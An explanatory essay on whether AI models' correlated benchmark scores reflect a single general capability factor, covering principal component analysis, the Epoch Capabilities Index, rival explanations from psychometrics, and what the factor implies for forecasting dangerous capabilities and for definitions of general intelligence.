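# What a general capability factor implies for AI risk arguments and for forecasting dangerous capabilities

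## What a general capability factor is and how it is measured

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the tasks can be as different as school mathematics, repairs to real software and graduate chemistry questions. Because the scores move together, one number per model captures much of the information in a long table of results. That number is the model's position on the general capability factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. The factor summarizes the scores, and calculating it does not show that it causes them.

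This factor bears on three questions about AI risk. The first is whether correlated scores support treating intelligence as one quantity that a machine can have more or less of, as arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often do. The second is whether a general score can forecast offensive cyber skill and help with biological weapons, the two dangerous capabilities that matter most here. Developers and governments want early warning of dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could enable severe harm if someone misuses them or if a misaligned system (one with aims its developers did not intend) uses them. The third is whether anyone can still build narrow systems if capabilities rise together. Narrow systems are strong in a chosen domain and weak or incapable outside it, and they look like a safer alternative to general ones.

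### From a table of scores to a correlation

Researchers estimate a general capability factor from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Each cell holds a score, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Many cells are empty in practice, because developers stop running old tests on new models and the new tests did not exist when the old models came out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but has scores for only 42% of the cells.

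A correlation, r, measures how closely models' scores on two tests move together. To calculate it, we express each score as its distance from that test's average, in standard deviations, then multiply each model's two results and average the products over all models. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0, a model's score on one test does not linearly predict its score on the other. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' rankings instead of their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, prefers ranks for benchmark data because scores bunch up as models approach a test's ceiling, which makes the relationship between tests nonlinear.

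A battery of tests shows a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively across the systems tested. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern for human mental tests in 1904 and proposed a single quantity, g, to account for it. Krakauer found the same pattern in language models. Among eight benchmarks with enough overlapping results, all 28 pairs correlated positively, from 0.42 to 0.96, averaging 0.82. But the criterion is weak, because even a correlation too small to be useful for prediction counts as positive. For example, in an overlapping set of six benchmarks, he put the correlation between HumanEval (short programming problems) and MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects) at 0.04.

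### The first principal component

Principal component analysis summarizes the correlations between benchmarks in a few numbers. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights constrained to add up to one. This sum is the first principal component, or PC1, and a model's value on it is one common estimate of its general capability. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with PC1, that captures the most remaining variance, and the procedure repeats until no variance is left.

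A simple case makes the percentages in this literature easier to read. Take k benchmarks and suppose that every pair correlates at the same positive value r. No benchmark stands out, so PC1 weights them all equally, each by 1/√k. The variance of a plain sum of standardised scores equals the sum of every entry in the correlation table, that is, k ones on the diagonal and k(k − 1) copies of r elsewhere. The weights divide this by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. Each standardised benchmark contributes a variance of 1, so the total is k, and

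share of variance explained by PC1 = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at r = 0.7, the first principal component (PC1) explains (1 + 2.8)/5, or 76%, of the variance. The other four components explain 6% each. The formula fits real data reasonably well. For models released between March 2023 and March 2024, Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.90 among four benchmarks and a PC1 share of 92%, where the formula gives 92.5%.

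PC1's share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. At the same r = 0.7, the share would be 85% with two benchmarks and 71% with fifty. Even with five uncorrelated benchmarks, it would be 20%. To avoid reading meaning into such a floor, analysts use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same shape, extract components from them, and keep only the real components that are larger than the random ones. Many analysts use factor analysis instead of principal components. Factor analysis models only the variance that tests share and leaves out the variance specific to each test, but the two methods answer much the same question here.

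A model's residual in a domain is the gap between its actual score and the score its general capability predicts. If a model's general capability predicts 60% on a coding test and the model gets 72%, its residual is 12 points. Some of that gap is noise, but some can be a real pattern, as Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* illustrates. In that analysis, the first principal component (PC1) explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Many scores in the data were missing, and the analysis filled them in from the nearest neighbours,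 so both the one-half figure and the second component are rough estimates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components need a complete table, and an index meant to run for years never has one. Tests also saturate: once every leading model scores above 95%, the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out and that Epoch AI borrowed from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core of it as a logistic curve:

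predicted score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope α sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

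The fitting procedure estimates every C, D and α together, using only test scores and not release dates or computing budgets. Two models that never took the same test can still receive comparable values if other models' results link their tests. Epoch AI then fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these anchors are arbitrary, an ECI score has no meaning on its own and neither does the ratio of two scores, but the difference between scores is informative. When the index launched, a gain of five points was associated with roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.

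Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the index as of September 2026, up from the 41 benchmarks given in Epoch AI's *Overview* earlier in the year. Each refit can shift a model's value even if the model's own scores have not changed, though Epoch AI expects these shifts to be slight. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate models on 18 capabilities fixed in advance, regard this instability as a basic flaw because a model's value depends on which other models and tests are included. The instability matters little for comparisons within one edition of the index, but it matters a good deal for a rule that sets a permanent threshold such as "ECI 165".

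The formula has only one C for each model, so a second ability, if one exists, would show up only as larger residuals. The ECI therefore assumes a general factor, and the evidence for that factor has to come from how well the curve fits and from analyses that could have found more dimensions. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable within its own domain.

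### Scores within one domain

Epoch AI computes a domain-specific ECI to see where a model departs from its general level. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates C using only benchmarks from one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. This model does as well on mathematics as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere. The five-point difference is a residual on the capability scale.

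The main limitation comes from the last step, in which Epoch AI rescales each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If mathematical skill had improved twice as much as software engineering skill between those two models, both domains would still show a rise of exactly 20 points. The rescaled scores therefore cannot show which domain has improved faster over the long run, because the procedure makes every domain advance at the general pace. They can still show a one-off jump by a single model, or a developer whose models go from weak to strong in a domain. The rescaling also gives each of the two anchor models the same score in every domain, so every other model's profile is relative to theirs.

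Two smaller limits affect forecasting. A domain value can rest on as few as two benchmarks, which is little evidence. The mathematics and software benchmarks are also inputs to the general ECI, so those domain indices agree with the general index partly because they share data. The Cyber ECI differs in that it adds many cyber tests from outside the general pool.

### How strong the pattern is

The most direct evidence that models good at one subject tend to be good at others comes from comparing benchmark correlations within and between subjects. Epoch AI did this for 15 benchmarks, sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics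 benchmark.

Those figures need some discounting, partly because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. The correlations also depend on the spread of models, as Epoch AI points out. The results on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models six years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only recent models is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks. The correlation could be 0.68 across several generations of models but much weaker among the five best models of a given month.

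A cleaner dataset supports the general picture. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built WILD, the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, using one evaluation framework throughout, so the table has no missing scores. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variance. With so many columns, the small-battery effect in the formula above cannot account for a share of that size. However, up to three components explained more variance than they would in random data. The researchers also used a statistical model of ability with several dimensions to predict a new AI model's results on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted. With only 16 of the new model's answers, the predictions were within seven percentage points on average. A one-dimensional version did about as well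 with 16 answers, but with 128 the version with several dimensions predicted better on every task. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and most of the tasks are short questions with clear answers. WILD is therefore weak evidence about long, open-ended work such as a cyber attack.

Other recent analyses report similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) extracted one factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance in a snapshot of frontier models, the most capable available, and parallel analysis retained only that component. The second result is more informative because a gap between old and new models is less likely to explain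 it in a snapshot of the frontier.

Benchmark results can have a dominant general factor and still reflect narrower abilities. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 openly available models answered individual questions on six benchmarks, and compared six possible structures for the abilities behind those answers. Six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, reproduced the correlations badly. One general ability reproduced them better but predicted unseen answers less well. The paper's preferred structure, which combines a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark, did well on both. The paper also re-ranked the models by the general factor alone. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model in its top 1% did. A general score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones without reliably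 ranking the strongest. Many entries on that leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so the numbers may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

### Why studies count different numbers of factors

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors rather than one in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. The factors correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. The study is now dated, since its models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Burnell and colleagues also describe the fit as somewhat poor, which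 is to be expected with barely more models than tasks.

The ADeLe Team contrast this result with the single factor that David Ilić found in the same year, and attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of models and tests. The choice of models matters because these methods detect only differences between them. If every model in a sample reads English fluently, or none does, reading explains none of the variation and no reading factor appears. The number and character of the factors can therefore change from one generation of models to the next without any flaw in the method. Krakauer may have found such a change. On his four benchmarks, the share of PC1 fell from 92% to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models. But he acknowledges that the newest group, with four models, is far too small to establish a second factor, and the 79.4% share in the later snapshot points the other way.

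The factors a study finds also depend on which tests it includes. A battery made up mostly of mathematics and reasoning problems will produce a factor that mostly reflects those skills. Burnell's battery included direct tests of next-word prediction, which formed a separate factor. Current batteries seldom include such tests, and without them that factor cannot appear. Different rules for deciding how many factors to keep add some further disagreement. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted versions of its model with one to twelve dimensions and selected four, which can correlate with one another, unlike principal components.

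The question of how many abilities models have can only be answered for a specified set of models and tests. One large factor plus some smaller structure best describes the recent data. This description covers differences between existing models on existing tests, and gives little information about a skill that no current benchmark measures.

### Proxy benchmarks

Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure because evaluators cannot have a model attack a live power grid or coach someone through making a pathogen. Instead, they use a proxy benchmark, a safe test whose score stands in for the dangerous capability. For example, they use hacking exercises on isolated machines in place of attacks on real networks, and written questions about laboratory procedure in place of actual lab work. Cybench, a set of such hacking exercises, is already one of the inputs to the ECI.

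A forecast that starts from a general score therefore has two steps, and either can fail. The first step is to predict the proxy score from general capability. If the prediction is poor, the error will be visible in the residuals once enough models have been tested. The second step is to infer from the proxy what a person could do with the model in the world. This inference can be wrong even when general capability predicts the proxy very well, and no correlation between benchmarks, however high, can be used to detect the error.

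## What could make scores on unrelated tests rise together

A general capability factor describes a table of scores, and several different processes could produce the same table. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about which of them produces human test scores, and Krakauer applies their main distinction to language models. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity, the first principal component of scores on a battery of mental tests. Psychological g would be a cause, a single capacity that makes a person do better on every test in the battery. A researcher can accept psychometric g and still doubt that psychological g exists. Similarly, a consumer price index summarizes thousands of prices in one number without making any of them rise.

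The two are easy to confuse in writing about AI. Epoch AI, for example, compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture "a broad, underlying capability", but the index could look much the same if no such capability existed. The difference matters most for skills that nobody has tested. If one ability drives all the scores, a model with more of it should also do better on untested tasks. If the skills are separate, a model could be much better or much worse at an untested skill than at the others.

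### One ability, or many overlapping skills

Spearman's own explanation of the positive manifold was a common cause. In his model each score has two parts:

score on test i = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the general ability of the person or model, λᵢ measures how strongly test i depends on it, and eᵢ covers everything specific to that test. If scores and g are measured in standard deviations and the eᵢ are unrelated to one another, tests i and j correlate at λᵢλⱼ, so two tests with λ = 0.84 correlate at about 0.7. On this account, subtracting λᵢg from every score should leave remainders that do not correlate.

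The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without a general ability. Suppose models have 1,000 small, independent skills, so a model's level on one doesn't help predict its level on another. Each test draws on 700 of these skills at random, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 700. On average, a second test will include 70% of the skills in the first, or 490. The correlation between the two scores is the number of shared skills divided by the number in each test, which is 490/700, or 0.7.

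The same calculation works for any share p of N skills. Each test uses pN of them, two tests have p²N in common, and the correlation is p²N/pN = p. With five tests and p = 0.7, the first principal component (PC1) would explain 76% of the variance, exactly as it would if a single ability drove all five. Tests that use different shares correlate at √(pᵢpⱼ), which is Spearman's formula with √pᵢ in place of λᵢ. When there are many skills, the two accounts therefore imply the same correlation table, and we can't distinguish them by analyzing it.

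A share of 0.7 is more plausible if it counts only the skills on which models differ. A skill that all models have, or that none has, contributes nothing to a correlation, while one on which they differ widely contributes a lot. If every skill counted equally, the average correlation of 0.82 that Krakauer found would require each benchmark to draw on 82% of all skills, which seems implausible for a chemistry quiz and a software repair. But almost every text benchmark requires a model to follow instructions, keep track of a long question and get through many steps without a slip. If models differ mainly in skills like these, most tests overlap heavily in the skills that affect the correlation. If just one such skill accounted for nearly all the differences, Thomson's account would turn into Spearman's.

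Krakauer also mentions mutualism, a theory from developmental psychology in which abilities strengthen one another as they grow. For example, a child who reads better learns more mathematics, and the mathematics helps with later reading. Suppose a model's direct training gives it levels a in coding and b in mathematics, with a and b independent and equally variable, and each point in one subject adds m points to the other. The final levels are then x = a + my and y = b + mx, and they correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.4, the correlation is 0.69. So modest mutual help, with no general ability at the start, is enough to produce a strong factor between two subjects that began unrelated.

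### Shared data, shared budgets and the calendar

The remaining explanations concern how developers make models. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could produce correlated scores without any shared mechanism. Text that all models share cannot by itself explain why one model beats another, but differences in the amount and quality of text can. A web collection mixes subjects such as chemistry, code, law and celebrity news, so a developer who gathers twice as much text, or filters it better, improves the training data on every subject at once.

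Money can make scores rise together, because a company that can afford specialists, data and computing time for coding can usually afford them for mathematics and office work too. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and they train their models with those in mind. Human test-takers are not usually built to do well on the test, so this source of correlation has no close counterpart in the psychological literature.

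Differences in release date can also make scores rise together. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests will correlate positively in any sample that spans several years. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is enough to move a model through most of the score range on a benchmark where scores climb steeply with ECI, such as ARC-AGI. The newer of two frontier models released a year apart will therefore outscore the older on many tests, whether or not the skills tested are related.

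Krakauer measured how much of his factor came from this trend. He fitted a straight line for each benchmark, predicting scores from release dates. The date alone explained 47% of the variance on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. If only a common trend connected those two benchmarks, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

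He then kept only the gap between each model's score and the score expected for its release date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by PC1 fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive. This is good evidence that differences in release date inflate the factor but don't create it. The correction is rough, though, and could remove too little or too much. Developers often release a large model and a small, cheap one within weeks of each other, so much of the variation in size remains. And if a real general ability has been growing year by year, removing the trend removes part of that ability.

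### Whether the factor is weakening

Another way to control for release date is to compare only models released at about the same time. Krakauer grouped his models into four release periods and computed the first principal component (PC1) of the same four benchmarks within each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
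| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the peak came when every laboratory used the same method, training larger models on more text. He attributes the decline to laboratories beginning to specialize, with new architectures, code training, tools and long chains of reasoning.

That account may be right, but samples this small cannot establish it. By the standard formula, a single correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. The interval for 0.73 among seven models runs from just below zero to 0.96, and for 0.43 among four models it runs from −0.91 to 0.98. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks narrows these ranges only somewhat, since every pair uses the same few models. Krakauer's permutation tests never confirmed a second component, and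 he could not run one on the newest period. Benchmark ceilings could also explain part of the fall. As leading models saturate GSM8K, its correlation with other benchmarks will drop even if the abilities being tested are as closely connected as before.

Krakauer also applied Spearman's test of the remainders. After he subtracted PC1 from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as between knowledge and code. But most of that negative average follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in PC1, so subtracting it amounts to subtracting each model's average. The remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so a high one has to be offset by low ones. If their variances are equal, their average correlation must be close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

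The arithmetic does not determine the pattern around that average. MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer identifies the first pair with reasoning and the second with fluent execution. But GSM8K and HumanEval are also easier, and models saturated them earlier, so the split could come from ceiling effects as well as from two kinds of ability.

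### "Claudiness" and the deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of general capability and "Claudiness" covers benchmarks created from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, using the best result for models with several reasoning settings. The first principal component (PC1) explained about half the variance. Its weights were fairly even across the leading benchmarks, from 0.30 on GPQA Diamond to 0.19 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems.

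Epoch AI offers two explanations for this component. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and developers fund all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation, since it played go better than any human but could do nothing else. Language models from a few years later fit the deep explanation, since they had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text but began to beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

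The deep explanation is close to Spearman's, and the contingent one combines the effects of shared budgets and shared ambitions. Mutualism and Thomson's overlapping skills fall between them. All of these explanations predict roughly the same benchmark scores, so Epoch AI looked at the second component for evidence that could distinguish them.

That component was the borderline one that favoured office work and computer use over vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because five versions of Claude scored highest on it. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI connects this to Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Claude became very good at agentic work but, without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, did not become exceptional there. If one ability determined all the scores, the work on agents should have improved Claude's mathematics too.

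Epoch AI calls this "not very strong evidence" for the contingent explanation, and there are reasons to be at least as cautious. The analyst interpreted the pattern only after finding it, when a colleague looked at the weights and said that it was Claude. Five versions of one product line are also much less informative than five unrelated models, because each version inherits data and methods from the last. Finally, a large general ability could exist even if developers emphasize different skills.

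Later results make the pattern more credible. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' domain-specific ECIs with their general ones. Most generations did better at software engineering than their general ECI predicts, and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, as the mathematics ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general ECIs. If Anthropic had begun to spend more on mathematics, we would expect this gap to narrow while the advantage in software remained, but we can't tell from the scores alone what it spent.

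The two companies' newest models differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model in September 2026, a general ECI of 166, a mathematics ECI of 170 and a software engineering ECI of 164. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower in general, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress.

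Part of that spread could be an artefact of the scale, because Epoch AI's rescaling aligns the domains only at its two anchor models, and Astra is 16 points above the higher of them. If progress in mathematics has sped up relative to software since GPT-5, every recent model will seem better at mathematics than at software. Comparing Astra and Fable within software engineering avoids this problem, because both are on the same scale. Fable leads there but trails overall, which a single score per model cannot show. The specialities in these data are real, but a difference of two or three points is small beside the 36 that separate Astra from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the general factor is dominant.

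### Separating scale from capability

Model size is the most obvious thing that could raise all scores together. A model with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, usually does better on most benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factors in earlier studies were largely proxies for size. He tested this idea on openly available models, using 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

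He first predicted each task's scores from the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. When he correlated the remaining variation, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but most of the correlation remains among models of equal size.

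Kearns's second step built size into the factor model, so that size helps to determine a model's capabilities, and the capabilities, plus measurement error, determine its scores. A conventional analysis had given one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while the new model gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. Kearns presents this as an advantage of his model, but most of the change came from the units of the scores, not from accounting for size. He had also applied a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and the transformation without any size term gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. His model also predicted unseen tasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

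Hardy and colleagues found a firmer link between size and the general factor in their analysis of more than 4,000 open models. They measured how consistently extra size helps across architectures, contributors and types of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text), using a reliability score that is 1 when the benefit is identical everywhere. For ordinary benchmark scores, the reliability was only 0.53, meaning that the benefit varied between groups by about as much as its average size. For the general factor, with the benchmark-specific factors separated out, it was 0.97. Extra size raises the general factor dependably, while its effect on the more specific factors differs from benchmark to benchmark and is sometimes negative.

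The general factor may be more than a measure of model size. Scale could raise a single general ability, which then improves every score. It could also improve thousands of separate skills at once, because a larger network has room for more facts and procedures. A statistical control for size removes the same variance in both cases. A researcher would have to change one skill while holding size constant to tell them apart.

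Counting factors does not settle the matter either. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extracted eight factors from the results of 60 models on 44 tasks and gave them names such as "domain QA" and "grad-level reasoning". Some groupings were surprising. Two question-answering tests ended up on different factors, while a reading test and a news-summary test shared one, presumably because both require finding the important content in a document. This is the kind of overlap Thomson had in mind. But the method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, and analysts can rotate a set of factors, mixing them in new proportions, without changing how well the set reproduces the data. A rotation can spread one broad factor over eight narrow ones. Maimon and colleagues therefore treat eight as a convenient number for their set of tasks and don't claim it is the true number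 of skills.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Since the rival accounts predict the same correlations, the evidence has to come from changing something. The natural experiment is to train a model in one domain and measure the gains in distant ones. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.7 across existing models, and that extra training raises one model's mathematics score by ten points on a common scale. The accounts now disagree about coding:

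- If the training raised a single general ability on which both tests depend equally, coding should also gain ten points.
- If it improved all the small skills that the mathematics test uses, and the coding test shares 70% of them, coding should gain seven.
- If the subjects help each other at the rate of m = 0.4, coding should gain four, and the gain may appear only after further training in which better mathematics makes coding easier to learn.
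- If the correlation came from shared budgets, broad data or the calendar, coding should hardly move.

Reinforcement learning is the obvious method, because developers already use it to train models on particular kinds of task. The model attempts a problem, receives a reward for success, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialized practice environments for particular industries. This is some evidence for the contingent explanation, since developers wouldn't need an environment for each industry if one kind of practice improved everything. It is not conclusive, because they might buy the environments even if training in each one also helped a great deal elsewhere.

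A good experiment would train several copies of one model, each in a different domain, with equal computing budgets. Testing every copy in every domain would give a table of gains, with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. If there were a single ability, the rows would look alike. If abilities were separate, nearly all the gains would be on the diagonal, where the training and test domains match. Under Thomson's account, the gains off the diagonal would be larger where the two domains share more skills, so training on mathematics would improve physics scores more than translation scores.

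Scores on unrelated tests could rise together for reasons other than a gain in general capability. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often teaches a model to write longer chains of reasoning, which could raise its scores in many subjects even if it has learned nothing new about them. Experimenters can check for this by setting the same limit on output length before and after training. They can also train a control copy with rewards unrelated to correctness to measure how much of the gain comes from practice with the format.

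Choosing a distant domain is harder. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark still follow the general factor, but notes that outsiders don't know what commercial models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them. Selection is also a problem, because a benchmark on which the best models fail attracts more attention than one on which they do as well as expected. Using models with fully public training data avoids the first problem, but these models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

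A failure to transfer would also be easy to overinterpret. In Spearman's equation, training on mathematics could raise e, the part specific to the mathematics test, and leave g, the general ability, unchanged. The experiment would then show that this kind of training does not raise g, but differences in g could still explain why existing models rank as they do. Those differences arise largely in the first stage of training, on text, so a complete test would have to intervene there too. For example, experimenters could train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, replacing most of the mathematics in one with other subjects. If the model trained on less mathematics scored lower only in mathematics and closely related subjects, separate skills would be the better explanation. If it also scored lower in law and history, a shared developer's budget could not be the only link between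 the subjects.

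## Whether correlated scores amount to general intelligence

Even if researchers found experimentally that a single ability lies behind all the scores, that ability might not be general intelligence, because the term has several meanings. Spearman used it for whatever makes people's results on different tests correlate. Others mean breadth of competence at a stated level, efficiency in learning new skills, or success across a wide range of environments. A general capability factor meets Spearman's standard almost by definition. The other standards apply to one system at a time, and a correlation across many systems can't show whether any one of them meets those standards.

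### A factor measures differences, not levels

Spearman worked partly from schoolchildren's marks. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he took general intelligence to be what they differed in. Language models have a general intelligence factor in this sense. But the correlation is calculated across several systems, so a system examined alone has no general factor, however capable it is.

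The invented scores below illustrate how weakly the factor and the level can be related. Eight systems, in two groups of four, take the same three tests.

| System | Coding | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A2 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A3 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| A4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| B1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B2 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| B3 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| B4 | 10% | 10% | 90% |

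The strength of the general factor in a group of systems doesn't show whether any of them is broadly capable. Every system in group A is close to useless, but each pair of tests correlates at exactly 1 and the first principal component (PC1) explains 100% of the variance. Group B contains three specialists and one system, B1, that is strong at everything. Each pair of tests in that group correlates at exactly 0, and PC1 explains 33% of the variance, the minimum for three tests.

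Putting all eight systems in one sample raises the correlation between each pair of tests to 0.41 and the share of variance explained by PC1 to 61%. B1 now belongs to a sample with a sizeable general factor, although B1 itself has not changed.

An index such as the ECI is somewhat more informative than a correlation alone, because a high ECI is good evidence of high scores on the tests in the index. To conclude that a model has general intelligence in any of the other senses, we also need to know how those scores compare with what people can do and whether performance on tasks outside the index follows the same pattern.

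### Ability or achievement

The ADeLe Team discuss the single factor that David Ilić found in 2023. In a 2024 article in the journal *Intelligence*, Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The tests covered four areas that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Scores on the tests all correlated positively with one another (a positive manifold), and Ilić and Gignac found a general factor. They also found a smaller factor that combined subject knowledge with reading and writing, which is plausible because language models learn facts and language from the same text.

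The study's main strength is its sample size. If all 591 models were independent, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.74, far narrower than the intervals for Krakauer's release periods. The real precision is lower because some models share a base or training data, but it is hard to dismiss the general factor as an accident of a few models. Larger models scored higher on both the general factor and the smaller one, though the gains diminished as size increased.

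Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and suggested that models, like people, may share an underlying efficiency in processing information. They left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning expertise a system has already acquired. A chemistry exam mark is ambiguous in the same way, because a student who learned the subject in a month can get the same mark as one who took three years.

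Children of the same age in the same school system have had roughly similar teaching, so psychologists can treat differences in what they know as some evidence of how well they learn. This argument is much weaker for language models, because developers train them on very different amounts of data. A model that leads on all 12 tests may have had more practice at all of them, so "achievement" is the safer description of what the scores measure until someone tests how well the model does on unfamiliar tasks.

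### Breadth at a stated level

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually require competence across many tasks, measured against human performance. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded performance and generality separately. Their "competent" level requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult, and their "expert" level requires the 90th percentile. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

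In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built a scale that compares AI systems with a well-educated adult and gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, vision and long-term memory. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

That zero affects how to interpret the factor, because an ability that every model lacks does not show up in a table of correlations. The general factor could explain 95% of the variance while every model lacked something that any employee has. Under a breadth definition, the missing ability would count against every model.

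Even with a definition of this kind, people must judge how many gaps a system may have. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He gave the model hard tasks in several fields. In one, it turned a small keyboard into a game console on the first try, without public instructions. His answer was "almost", or "Jagged AGI", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

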